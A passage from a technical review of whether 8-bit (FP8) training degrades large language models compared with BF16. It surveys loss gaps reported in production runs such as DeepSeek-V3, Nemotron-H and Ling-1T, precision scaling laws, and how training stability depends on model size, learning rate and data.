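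Selective publication may be a bigger concern than bias in the tests themselves. Companies have little reason to publish recipes that failed, and several of these reports give only an upper limit or a plotted curve, when a final loss would have been more useful.

The evidence seems to lack a complete, well-matched pair of FP8 and BF16 runs of at least a trillion tokens from an academic or public research group. The closest is the FP8 trial in *Apertus*, but it had no parallel BF16 run, so it can't show the difference in quality between the two formats.

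The long comparisons with a BF16 run are as follows. "Dense" and "MoE" (mixture of experts) describe the model, and all the sizes are total parameters:

| Source | Model | Tokens | FP8 scaling | Difference in loss from BF16 | Benchmarks compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | MoE, 16 billion | 1.33 trillion | blocks | below 0.25% | none published |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | MoE, 230 billion | 0.9 trillion | blocks | below 0.25% | none published |
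| *Every Activation Boosted* | MoE, 1 trillion | 0.9 trillion | blocks | about 0.1% on average, at most 0.25% | no significant difference |
| Mishra and colleagues | MoE, 16 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP8 | within 0.1% at the end | none published |
| Mishra and colleagues | dense, 8 billion | 15 trillion | MXFP8, simulated | at most about 0.005 nats | level |
| *Nemotron-H* | dense, 8 billion | 3 trillion | per tensor | typically below 0.1%, wider at the end | none published for this pair |
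| *Nemotron-H* | dense, 8 billion | 15 trillion | per tensor | typically below 0.1% | level or better |
| NVIDIA | dense, 8 billion (three set-ups) | 1 trillion | per tensor and MXFP8 | curves overlap, no figure | level on average |
| Fishman and colleagues | dense, 7 billion | up to 2 trillion | per tensor, with Smooth-SwiGLU | curves close, no figure | level |
| Hoang Trong and colleagues | dense, 3 billion | 1 trillion | per tensor | none published | about 1 point lower, with unequal batch sizes |

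## What do the largest production runs show?

The largest FP8 runs show that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can train on 15 trillion tokens or more without collapsing and end up among the best open models of its time. They can't rule out that FP8 lowered quality, because no developer has published a full BF16 run of the same model for comparison.

Comparing the finished model with a rival doesn't solve this problem, because the two also differ in their training data, which can affect benchmark scores far more than precision does. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 550 billion parameters, describes a test run in which adding synthetic practice questions to the last 100 billion tokens raised the GPQA score from 30.8 to 41.9. The finished Ultra scored 79.1 on MMLU-Pro, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a later version of DeepSeek-V3, scored 63.3. NVIDIA trained Ultra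 mostly in 4 bits, but its higher score doesn't establish that 4-bit training is better than 8-bit.

However, a production run can rule out severe damage. The standard 13-billion-parameter model that failed in Databricks' tests had half the average benchmark score of its BF16 counterpart. A developer would almost certainly notice a drop that large in a model meant for release.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Pre-training took less than two months and 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the model to longer texts and fine-tuning it brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and test runs.

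DeepSeek-V3's low training cost is not evidence that FP8 saved much. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 on about as much text and used 11 times as many GPU-hours, but Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters for each token (405 billion against 37 billion), which is enough to explain the whole difference.

The DeepSeek-V3 run is better evidence on stability. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the team had no "irrecoverable loss spikes" and never returned to an earlier checkpoint. This doesn't rule out spikes that subsided on their own. Even so, Fishman and colleagues saw a Llama 2 run diverge after about 200 billion tokens, and the DeepSeek-V3 run was over 70 times as long.

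The finished DeepSeek-V3 model was also strong. *Nemotron-H* lists scores on ten benchmarks for both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 leads on six by 2.7 to 12.6 points, ties on one, and trails on three by at most 1.2 points. This comparison can't show whether BF16 training would have added half a point to each of DeepSeek-V3's scores.

### Nemotron-H 56B

NVIDIA trained its 56-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model on 20 trillion tokens with 6,144 H100s. The model has a twelfth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, but because it is dense, training it took about twice as much arithmetic.

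The recipe was simpler than DeepSeek's, with one scaling factor per matrix and a few layers at each end of the network in BF16. This bears on Lee and colleagues' argument that earlier FP8 recipes were not stable enough to save money. They reason that DeepSeek would otherwise not have had to write its own multiplication software to scale small blocks and sum more precisely.

Nemotron-H weakens that argument because it completed a longer run with coarse scaling, which uses one factor per matrix. But the failed Apertus trial also used one factor per matrix, so coarse scaling can work in a very long run but doesn't work for every model.

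NVIDIA compared the finished Nemotron-H with two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, on 17 tests. Nemotron-H scored highest on nine, Qwen on seven and Llama on one. NVIDIA ran Nemotron-H in FP8 for these tests and the other two in BF16.

FP8 may have been the more favourable choice. The 56-billion-parameter model eventually scored better in FP8, whereas NVIDIA's smaller FP8-trained models usually scored slightly better in BF16. NVIDIA doesn't explain the change or say how large the difference was.

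One possible explanation is that training adjusts the rest of the network to compensate for some of the rounding errors, which it can do because the same weights always round to the same FP8 values. Running the model in BF16 removes the rounding errors but leaves the adjustments, which then cause small errors. Qiao's 128-million-parameter models also seemed to adapt, but they still did better in BF16. A larger model with far more training may adapt more fully, or the difference may be noise in the benchmarks.

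Either way, the result supports running the model in FP8. It doesn't show that FP8 training preserved the model's quality, because both tests used the same FP8-trained weights, and BF16 training might have produced better ones.

### Llama 4

Meta's announcement of the Llama 4 models, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), has one sentence about FP8. It states that Meta used FP8 "without sacrificing quality" and that the largest model, Behemoth, ran on 32,000 GPUs at 390 teraFLOPS each. The announcement doesn't describe the recipe or the stability of the run, and it doesn't include a comparison with BF16.

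Behemoth has nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active for each token, and the Llama 4 training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens. Training it on that much data would have taken about 16 times as much arithmetic as training DeepSeek-V3. But Behemoth was still training when Meta announced it. According to *llama 4*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's personal website, Meta abandoned it before release because it performed poorly. Nothing published connects the poor performance to FP8, but Behemoth, the largest FP8 run that any developer has disclosed, is not evidence that FP8 preserves quality.

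Behemoth's 390 teraFLOPS per GPU is only about 1.2 times the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, which averaged about 330 in BF16 by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter and token. However, mixture-of-experts models like Behemoth generally use GPUs less efficiently than dense models like Llama 3.1 405B.

### Ling-1T and DeepSeek-V4

Ling-1T comes closest to a full-size controlled comparison. Ant Group trained the trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens in FP8 and compared it with a BF16 version over the first 900 billion tokens. The loss gap was small, as described in the previous section.

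Ant Group also changed the model to suit FP8. In early experiments, it found severe outliers in the activations and gradients of the linear layer that produces attention's queries, keys and values. These outliers grew from layer to layer. Normalising the queries and keys suppressed them and reduced FP8 errors throughout the network. It also monitored FP8 errors in every layer during training, so that engineers could step in before the loss showed a problem.

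The comparison slightly favours FP8 because the model was designed with FP8 in mind, and a developer training in BF16 might have chosen a different design. The bias is probably small, since normalising queries and keys also improves stability in higher precision.

Most of Ling-1T's speed gain came from engineering other than FP8. *Every Activation Boosted* reports that the first FP8 version reached 16.9% of the hardware's peak speed. Better scheduling, communication and recomputation raised this to 31.4%, an 86% improvement, while FP8 itself contributed about 15%.

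DeepSeek had much more trouble training DeepSeek-V4 than DeepSeek-V3. It kept V3's training infrastructure and mentions an "existing FP8 training framework" when describing a later stage, so it probably pre-trained both versions of V4 (284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters) in FP8.

Loss spikes kept returning, and restoring an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The routing seemed to worsen the outliers behind the spikes, so besides limiting the activation function, DeepSeek separated the routing from the rest of the network. When a spike occurs, the software returns to a slightly earlier point in training and resumes with experts chosen by a slightly older copy of the weights. This slows training by about 20% while it is active, so the software later switches back to normal routing.

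*DeepSeek-V4* does not fully explain why these measures work. FP8 could have contributed to the instability, since it handles outliers less well than BF16. But DeepSeek also changed the optimizer, the attention design and the connections between layers, and any of these changes could have made the model less stable than V3. Only a BF16 run from the same checkpoint could separate the effect of FP8 from the effects of those changes.

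### Testing a full-size run with BF16 branches

NVIDIA ran such a test on Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it trained on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. At three points, it made a copy of the model and trained the copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, then compared its loss with that of the main run. Together, the three branches processed only about 1% as many tokens as the main run, so they were far cheaper than a second full run. The NVFP4 loss was higher by these amounts:

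| Start of the BF16 branch | Average gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Average gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

A BF16 branch can underestimate how much low precision reduces quality, because it starts from weights already trained on trillions of tokens in 4-bit, and 74 billion tokens in BF16 may not be enough to undo the effects. In the first two branches, the gap between the BF16 and 4-bit runs was larger at the end than at the start.

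The 0.03% in the last row does not show recovery either, because the main run was diverging by then and the BF16 copy diverged with it. Low-precision multiplication therefore did not keep the divergence going, although it could have damaged the weights earlier. NVIDIA never found the cause. It avoided the problem by going back to 15 trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate early and ending the run at 20 trillion.

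NVIDIA did trace an earlier divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a 16-bit format. Engineers had switched from FP32 to BF16 for summing the output layer's gradients, to speed up communication between GPUs. Ultra also learns to predict tokens further ahead, and these extra predictions add only small terms to the sum. BF16 has too few mantissa bits to keep those terms, so they were lost to swamping. Training stabilized after NVIDIA returned to an earlier checkpoint and summed the gradients in FP32 again.

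A divergence in a low-precision run thus does not prove that the 4-bit or 8-bit multiplications caused it. The Apertus trial is stronger evidence against FP8 because going back to BF16 solved the problem, although the change in batch size may have played a part.

The largest runs compare as follows:

| Model | Total parameters (active per token) | Training tokens | Number format and scaling | BF16 comparison at full size | Reported instability |
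|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | FP8, blocks | none | no rollbacks |
| Nemotron-H | 56 billion (all) | 20 trillion | FP8, one factor per matrix | none | none reported |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion (288 billion) | over 30 trillion in the data mixture | FP8, recipe undisclosed | none published | undisclosed |
| Ling-1T | 1 trillion (51 billion) | 20 trillion | FP8, blocks | first 0.9 trillion tokens | none in the comparison |
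| DeepSeek-V4, smaller version | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | probably FP8, blocks | none published | repeated loss spikes |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger version | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | probably FP8, blocks | none published | repeated loss spikes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | mostly NVFP4 | three branches of 74 billion tokens | two divergences |

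### Developers that use BF16 or don't disclose their format

FP8 has spread well beyond DeepSeek, but not every developer has adopted it. The clearest example is Apertus, whose developers tried FP8 and returned to BF16. They later helped create the more stable FOG designs, but *Apertus* explains that this work came after the main run had started, too late to change the model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't normally disclose the number formats they use to train their flagship models. The public record therefore comes mainly from developers that release their weights, and it can't show how common FP8 is among the strongest models.

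### The move to 4-bit training

NVIDIA has already moved some of its production training to 4 bits. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes stable NVFP4 training on up to 25 trillion tokens, and both Ultra and the smaller Nemotron 3 Super used the format for pre-training. DeepSeek-V4 uses 4 bits more sparingly. After pre-training, DeepSeek rounds the expert weights to 4 bits so that the finished model is cheaper to run, but converts them back to FP8 for the arithmetic during training. NVIDIA used FP8 as the baseline in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), but later comparisons mostly use BF16:

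| Source | Model | Baseline | How much higher the NVFP4 loss was |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | FP8 | below 1%, then slightly above 1.5% as the learning rate fell |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | Nemotron 3 Nano, 3 billion active parameters | BF16 | below 1% |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | mixture of experts, 8 billion active parameters | BF16 | below 0.6% |
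| Agrusa and colleagues | Nemotron 3 Nano, 1 trillion tokens | BF16 | below 0.81% at the end |
| Agrusa and colleagues | Nemotron-H, 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | BF16 | below 1.2% at the end |

Most of these gaps are several times as large as the 0.1% to 0.25% gaps in the long FP8 comparisons, so FP8 is now the more accurate option for some developers. NVIDIA tested this on Nemotron 3 Super by switching from NVFP4 to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens and continuing to 20.6 trillion. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the loss improved but no benchmark score showed a lasting gain, so NVIDIA kept the entire final run in NVFP4.

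## Does the penalty grow with model size?

In runs that finish normally, the loss gap between FP8 and 16-bit training does not clearly grow between about 100 million and hundreds of billions of parameters. However, several recipes that worked in small models did badly or broke down in larger ones, so success in a small test doesn't make a recipe safe for a large run. Researchers have also fitted scaling laws that include precision, but these laws differ on how the gap changes with size, and they don't predict failures.

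### The gap in runs that finish

The 2022 series by Micikevicius and colleagues is the best evidence on how the gap in loss between 8-bit and 16-bit training changes with model size, because it covers the widest range of sizes with a single recipe. The gap was between 0.0038 and 0.0052 nats at all five sizes, from 126 million to 175 billion parameters. Allowing for rounding in the published perplexities, it grew by at most 0.0013 nats between the smallest model and the largest, which is about 1,400 times the size.

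The penalty is flat in nats across model sizes. As a percentage of the loss, it rises from 0.18% at the smallest size to 0.24% at the largest, because larger models have a lower loss. A paper that reported only percentages would show the penalty growing by a third.

The gap was also nearly constant for Databricks' µnit Scaling models, which used one recipe from 1 to 13 billion parameters. Databricks' standard models were slightly better than BF16 at 1 billion parameters and 0.003 nats worse at 7 billion, but noise could easily explain a change that small.

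Other comparisons extend the range of sizes and training lengths, but the recipe changes from row to row:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | FP8 scaling | Loss gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 3 billion | ordinary FP8, three seeds | 0.0056 nats (0.18%) | Qiao |
| about 1 billion | 31.5 billion | fixed factors | 0.010 nats (0.39%) | Narayan and colleagues |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | fixed factors | 0.011 nats (0.52%) | Narayan and colleagues |
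| 8 billion | 3 trillion | one factor per matrix | typically below 0.1% | *Nemotron-H* |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | MXFP8 | at most about 0.005 nats | Mishra and colleagues |
| 16 billion (mixture of experts) | 1.33 trillion | blocks | below 0.25% | DeepSeek |
| 230 billion (mixture of experts) | 0.9 trillion | blocks | below 0.25% | DeepSeek |
| 1 trillion (mixture of experts) | 0.9 trillion | blocks | about 0.1% on average | Ant Group |

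The largest gaps occur with fixed scaling factors, and the trillion-parameter model has one of the smallest. This doesn't show that larger models lose less quality in FP8, because the larger models in the table also had more careful training recipes, and most of them use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

Even with a single recipe, the effect of model size is unclear if training length also changes. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* compares seven model sizes with MXFP8 in the forward pass only. The gap fell from 0.005 at 160 million parameters to −0.001 at 540 million. But all seven models used about the same amount of compute, so the smallest trained on about 23 billion tokens and the largest on 7 billion. The gap may have shrunk because the models were larger or because they trained on fewer tokens, and differences this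 small could also be noise.

### Recipes that fail only in larger models

While developing its FP8 recipe, NVIDIA found that results from models with fewer than 8 billion parameters did not carry over to larger ones. *Nemotron-H* therefore says it is very important to test on models with at least 8 billion parameters. The paper doesn't describe the small-model results, so it is unclear whether they made bad recipes look good, good ones look bad, or both.

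Other teams' results mostly show the first problem. E5M2 gradients in MXFP8, the attention fault that Tang and colleagues described, and Databricks' standard FP8 recipe all did little or no visible harm in smaller models but clear harm in larger ones. Databricks' recipe failed only at 13 billion parameters, so even a test at 8 billion might have missed that failure.

The MXFP8 runs in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* also became unstable mainly when the models were larger and trained for longer. The paper's simplified networks help separate the effect of size from that of training length. At a fixed learning rate, FP32 training stayed stable up to larger sizes than low-precision training. The formats differed most often in medium-sized networks, probably because small ones were stable in either format and the largest were often unstable even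 in FP32.

One plausible reason larger models are more fragile is that they usually have more layers, and outliers can build up from layer to layer. This happened in one of the failed runs in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*. But size alone doesn't make FP8 fail, since DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-1T were both trained successfully with it.

### Why a short test of a large model can mislead

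The same paper has a result that seems to point the other way. With attention in FP8, every standard design it tested diverged, but the larger models processed more tokens first. The paper reports the token counts, and the last two columns follow from its batch sizes and model sizes:

| Design | Parameters | Tokens before divergence | Training steps | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 390 million | 0.7 billion | 1,300 | 1.8 |
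| Llama 3 | 1.5 billion | 1.1 billion | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 6.6 billion | 3,100 | 0.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 390 million | 3.3 billion | 6,300 | 8.5 |
| OLMo 2 | 1.5 billion | 15.9 billion | 15,200 | 10.6 |

Size itself probably didn't delay the failures. The batch size doubled from each model size to the next, so a larger model processed more tokens in every step. The 1.5-billion-parameter Llama model failed after fewer steps than the 390-million-parameter one. The peak learning rate also fell as model size increased, from 0.001 to 0.00025 and then 0.00015, and the smaller updates could have postponed the failures. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the larger of the two models that diverged did so sooner.

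Because the problem appeared later in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a test of 5 billion tokens would have exposed it in both smaller models but missed it in the largest. Tests of large models tend to be short because each token takes more compute, so they may well stop before a failure that a smaller model would have shown.

This also limits the evidence for the FOG designs, which were trained with FP8 attention for only 20 billion tokens at 8 billion parameters. OLMo 2 trained for almost five times as many tokens before failing at 1.5 billion parameters as it did at 390 million. If that number grew fivefold again at 8 billion parameters, OLMo 2 would fail after nearly 80 billion tokens, and a 20-billion-token run would end before the failure appeared.

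A convincing test therefore needs a large model and a long training run, as in NVIDIA's trillion-token experiments for *Nemotron-H*. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 0.7% of the arithmetic of the final 56-billion-parameter run, so a matched pair of such runs would add less than 1.5%.

### A scaling law based on effective parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that low precision acts like a reduction in model size. They kept the form of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law but replaced the number of parameters, N, with a smaller "effective" number:

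L = A/N_eff^α + B/D^β + E

N_eff = N × f_weights × f_activations × f_attention

Each factor depends on the number of bits, P:

f = 1 − e^(c − P/γ)

More bits bring f closer to 1. The constants γ and c describe how sensitive each part of the model is to rounding:

| Part of the model | γ | c | f at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.67 | 0.30 | 0.932 |
| Activations | 2.21 | 1.41 | 0.891 |
| Keys and values in attention | 0.96 | 2.42 | 0.997 |

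The product of the three factors is 0.828, so an 8-bit model should perform like a 16-bit model with 17% fewer parameters.

Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to 465 training runs, using models with 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion training tokens, and checked it on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. The fitted runs used integer formats and rounded only the forward pass.

The estimate of the best precision is based on the assumption that training compute is proportional to N × D × P, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and P is the precision in bits, so halving the bits halves the compute. If a developer can choose all three freely, the best precision is about 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. With fewer bits, the model has to grow too much to compensate. A test with floating-point models of 220 million to 1.6 billion parameters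 gave an optimum in the same region.

In practice, FP8 makes training less than twice as fast. Under this law, FP8 is worthwhile only if it makes training more than 1.21 times (1/0.828) as fast, because a developer could otherwise do better by training a smaller model in BF16. The whole-run speedups in the first section ranged from almost nothing to 1.5 times, so some would not be fast enough.

If the model size is fixed in advance, the best precision rises with the logarithm of the computing budget, so a small model trained on a very large amount of text may need more than 8 bits.

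Kumar and colleagues also found that too much training data can harm a model, but only when a developer trains it in high precision and then reduces its weights to a few bits. The damage from this conversion grows with the number of training tokens and can eventually outweigh the benefit of the extra data. At 8 bits, reaching that point would take an unrealistic amount of data. The effect becomes noticeable at around 5 bits in models trained on well over a thousand tokens per parameter.

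### A law for floating-point formats

*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), from Tencent and several universities, treats exponent and mantissa bits separately. It adds a penalty to the usual scaling law:

penalty = (D^β / N^α) × log₂B / [γ × (x + 0.5)^δ × (m + 0.5)^ν]

Here x is the number of exponent bits, m the number of mantissa bits and B the number of values that share a scaling factor. The fitted constants are α = 0.2368, β = 0.5162, γ = 11,334.5, δ = 3.1926 and ν = 2.9543.

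The team fitted the law to 358 training runs, using models with 41 to 679 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion tokens, and then checked it on models with 1.2, 7 and 70 billion parameters. According to the law, E4M3 is the best split between exponent and mantissa bits for an 8-bit format, and E5M2 would have a 42% higher penalty.

The best precision is between 4 and 8 bits for training runs of 10²¹ to 10³¹ operations. For training on 15 trillion tokens with blocks of 128, the formula gives about 6.5 bits. The paper suggests starting in FP8 or even a 4-bit format and moving to BF16 or FP32 as training goes on. In their trial, the Apertus developers instead moved from higher to lower precision.

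This law also predicts that extra data can harm a model during low-precision training itself. As D grows, the ordinary data term falls but the penalty rises, and beyond a certain number of tokens the penalty rises faster than the data term falls. For a one-billion-parameter model, the paper puts this point at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in E4M3 and 0.4 trillion in the 4-bit format E2M1.

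With a scaling factor for every 32 values, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in E4M3 would reach the turning point, where rounding cancels the entire benefit of an additional token, at about 61 trillion tokens. At 15 trillion, rounding would already cancel about a quarter of that benefit. None of this has been observed in FP8. Even the smallest model in the study would not reach the turning point in E4M3 until about 13 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times the length of the longest run.

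### Do the laws fit actual FP8 runs?

Mishra and colleagues' MXFP8 model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, is a good test because it is far larger than the models used for fitting. Under the law of Kumar and colleagues, the parameter term for a model of that size is

4,299 / (8 × 10⁹)^0.4965 = 0.052 nats

Reducing the effective size to 82.8% raises this term by 9.8%, or 0.0051 nats. In the floating-point law, D^β/N^α is about 28,600, log₂32 is 5 and the denominator is about 55.9 million, so the penalty is 28,600 × 5 / 55.9 million, or 0.0026 nats. The measured gap was at most about 0.005 nats.

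Both predictions are close to the measured limit, but the laws do much worse elsewhere:

| Model | Prediction of Kumar and colleagues | Prediction of the floating-point law | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 0.0051 | 0.0026 | at most about 0.005 |
| 128 million parameters, 3 billion tokens | 0.040 | 0.0002 | 0.0056 |
| 175 billion parameters, 2022 series | 0.0011 | depends on the token count | 0.0045 |

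For Qiao's 128-million-parameter model, the first law predicts a gap about seven times too large. Integer formats may explain part of this, since they usually lose more accuracy than floating-point formats with the same number of bits, but they can't explain the trend with size. The law predicts that the gap shrinks by a factor of 36 between 126 million and 175 billion parameters, but the measured gap hardly changed.

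The floating-point law underestimates the gap in Qiao's model by a factor of about 25, even assuming one scaling factor per row. One reason is that the experiments behind the law rounded only the three least damaging of the six inputs to a layer's matrix multiplications, leaving others, such as the forward activations, in higher precision. This recipe would not speed up training on current GPUs, which need both inputs to a multiplication in the same precision.

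In long runs, this law may instead overestimate the loss gap. With one scaling factor per row, it predicts a gap of 0.0067 nats for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The gaps in *Nemotron-H* were typically below about 0.002 nats, although NVIDIA used even coarser scaling.

In Databricks' µnit Scaling models, size and training data grew together, each rising about eightfold from the smallest model to the largest. Over that range, the gap went from 0.010 to 0.011 nats. It should have fallen to about a third of its starting value under the first law and risen by 80% under the second.

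The main difficulty is that 8-bit rounding has very little effect on models small enough to train hundreds of times. The largest E4M3 penalty that the floating-point law predicts for any of the fitted runs is 0.0018 nats, for a model with 41 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. That is less than the standard deviation between seeds for the similar-sized models in the second section. The law's constants therefore depend mostly on runs in coarser formats, and its prediction for FP8 is an extrapolation in precision as well as in model size and data.

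Kumar and colleagues tried a penalty that depended only on precision, which would give the same gap at every size. On runs held back from fitting, it explained 71% of the variation in loss, compared with 82% for the formula based on effective parameters. But those runs included formats with very few bits, where the damage is much greater, so the formula that fits better overall may not fit better for FP8.

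Newer work has begun to combine these ideas. In a 2026 law called Quartet, rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of parameters, while rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective number of training tokens. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) adds separate terms for lasting errors from both passes. If those terms are roughly constant for FP8, they could explain why the gap changes so little with model size. However, the paper's experiments stop at 0.9 billion parameters and 35.8 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) begins a mathematical theory of these effects for linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model.

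None of these laws can predict whether a run will diverge, because they describe the final loss of runs that trained successfully. Kumar and colleagues excluded runs with 3-bit activations, many of which diverged. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* could fit a scaling law to its MXFP8 models only after stabilizing training by keeping either the activations or the whole backward pass in BF16.

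## Is 8-bit training more sensitive to settings and data?

FP8 training probably works over a narrower range of settings than BF16. In several tests, mostly of small models, it became unstable at learning rates or with model designs that caused few problems in higher precision. Some of this sensitivity came from a fault in one recipe and disappeared once the fault was fixed. No published test isolates the effect of data, so we don't know whether FP8 also needs cleaner data.

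### The cost argument

Lee and colleagues, at the Korean company NAVER Cloud, argue that the important question about FP8 is whether it saves money. Faster steps reduce the cost only if the run needs about as many of them as in BF16, with no extra tuning and few restarts. They accept that FP8 training can work, but argue that finding suitable settings and risking a failed run cost more than the faster arithmetic saves.

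If FP8 makes each step s times as fast, it saves this share of the BF16 training time:

saving = 1 − 1/s

8-bit training saves time overall only if any extra tuning, restarts and steps take less time than the faster training saves. *Every Activation Boosted* reports a 15% speed gain for Ling-1T, which cuts training time by 13%. Zhang and colleagues measured a 34% gain on a 7-billion-parameter model, which cuts it by 25%. *ZGCM-1* estimates a gain of about 50%, which would cut it by a third, but that gain includes other improvements to the training system.

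An occasional restart uses up only a small part of these savings. When the Apertus developers abandoned their FP8 trial, they discarded about 300 billion tokens of training, or 2% of the full run. Repeating a whole run would take far more computing time than FP8 saves.

Lee and colleagues also object that checking the quality of an FP8 run requires a full BF16 run. Short BF16 branches, like those NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, take much less compute but are a less reliable check.

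### FP8 on two datasets

Lee and colleagues tested FP8 in practice with MS-AMP, the software library behind FP8-LM. They chose its mildest setting, which uses FP8 for matrix multiplications and weight gradients but stores the weights in 16 bits.

They first trained a Llama model with 120 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a carefully filtered collection of educational web pages. The FP8 and BF16 models learned equally fast. They then trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on OpenWebText, an older collection of web pages. This time the FP8 loss stayed above the BF16 loss, even after six times as many steps. The gap was much larger when the output layer also ran in FP8.

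Lee and colleagues suggest that FP8 may work well only on clean data. This would matter to developers who can't filter heavily, such as those working with medical text or languages that have little text online. But the two tests also used different model designs and programs, so the data may not be the cause of the different results. About a tenth of BF16 runs diverged in the GPT-2 program, so it may be unusually sensitive to rounding.

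A proper test would be to train one model on both datasets in both formats. NVIDIA came close when it trained Llama 3 8B on a public dataset and an internal one, and FP8 did about as well as BF16 on both. However, developers usually filter such data and tune their settings before a long run, so the published successes are weak evidence of how FP8 would perform on messier text.

### Removing bits one at a time

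Lee and colleagues also simulated formats between BF16 and FP8 by removing bits from BF16. In their notation, BF16 is E8M7, for eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits.

Removing one exponent bit from BF16 (giving E7M7) stopped a small Llama model from learning at all. The cause was the loss of the largest values, since limiting only the smallest ones did no harm. This is puzzling because seven exponent bits should still allow values up to about 10¹⁹, far above FP16's maximum of 65,504. Leaving the output layer in BF16 let the model learn, though it remained unstable, so the problem may have been specific to that layer.

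Removing mantissa bits caused failures that took longer to appear. Llama models with 7 billion parameters diverged within 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, when trained with three or four mantissa bits. With five bits, a 7-billion-parameter model still looked normal after 5,000 steps, but a 120-million-parameter model diverged during a run of 100,000 steps.

To detect such problems before the loss rises, the team measured what they call loss landscape sharpness. They take the model's logits for the last token of a text, which are the raw scores it gives to every possible next token. A search then finds the small change to these scores that raises the loss most:

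sharpness = 100 × (highest nearby loss − current loss) / (1 + current loss)

"Nearby" means that each logit y can change by at most 0.0005 × (|y| + 1). The 7-billion-parameter models gave these values:

| Format | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps | After 5,000 steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E8M3 | 0.209 | 1.306 | 1.927 | diverged |
| E8M4 | 0.205 | 0.734 | 1.439 | diverged |
| E8M5 | 0.191 | 0.352 | 0.628 | still normal |
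| E8M6 | 0.191 | 0.229 | 0.248 | still normal |
| BF16 (E8M7) | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.215 | still normal |

Sharpness rose faster with every bit removed. When the team switched an E8M3 model back to BF16 after 6,000 steps, its sharpness fell from 1.35 at step 7,000 to 0.24 at step 44,000. But the sharpness at which runs diverged varied with the set-up, so no single value can be used to predict divergence.

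The formula also makes sharpness depend heavily on the size of the logits, because it allows larger logits to change more. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1. If the important logits are all around 10 in size, the sharpness is about 0.3, but if they are around 100, it is about 2.8. Adding the same number to every logit can therefore raise the sharpness without changing any prediction. Sharpness can still be a useful warning, since drifting logits are a known symptom of unstable training.

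### Why the simulation was harsher than real FP8

E8M3 has as many mantissa bits as E4M3, so its early failure looks like bad news for FP8. But the simulation by Lee and colleagues differed from normal FP8 training in several ways:

- It cut off the surplus mantissa bits, whereas FP8 conversion rounds to the nearest value. In the first section's example, E4M3 rounds 0.28 to 0.28125, but cutting off bits gives 0.25. Cutting also always makes numbers smaller in magnitude, so the errors don't average out.
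- It reduced the precision of the results of each multiplication as well as the inputs. FP8 recipes normally keep the results in at least 16 bits.
- It included the output layer, which most recipes leave in BF16.
- It used no scaling factors. This matters for the exponent test, because scaling is what allows FP8 to work with only four or five exponent bits.

Mishra and colleagues later trained an 8-billion-parameter model with E4M3 inputs on 15 trillion tokens, over a thousand times as many as the E8M3 model processed before its training failed. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to whether an FP8 run will fail, but it is better evidence that training generally becomes less stable as mantissa bits are removed.

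### Learning rates and model designs

A higher learning rate makes the difference between formats easier to see. Lee and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models in E8M5 and BF16 at the default rate and at ten times that rate, with 18 seeds for each combination. None of the runs diverged, but the E8M5 runs had more loss spikes than the BF16 runs, especially at the higher rate.

*Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* found a similar pattern in its simplified networks, which it trained in FP32 and MXFP8 at five learning rates:

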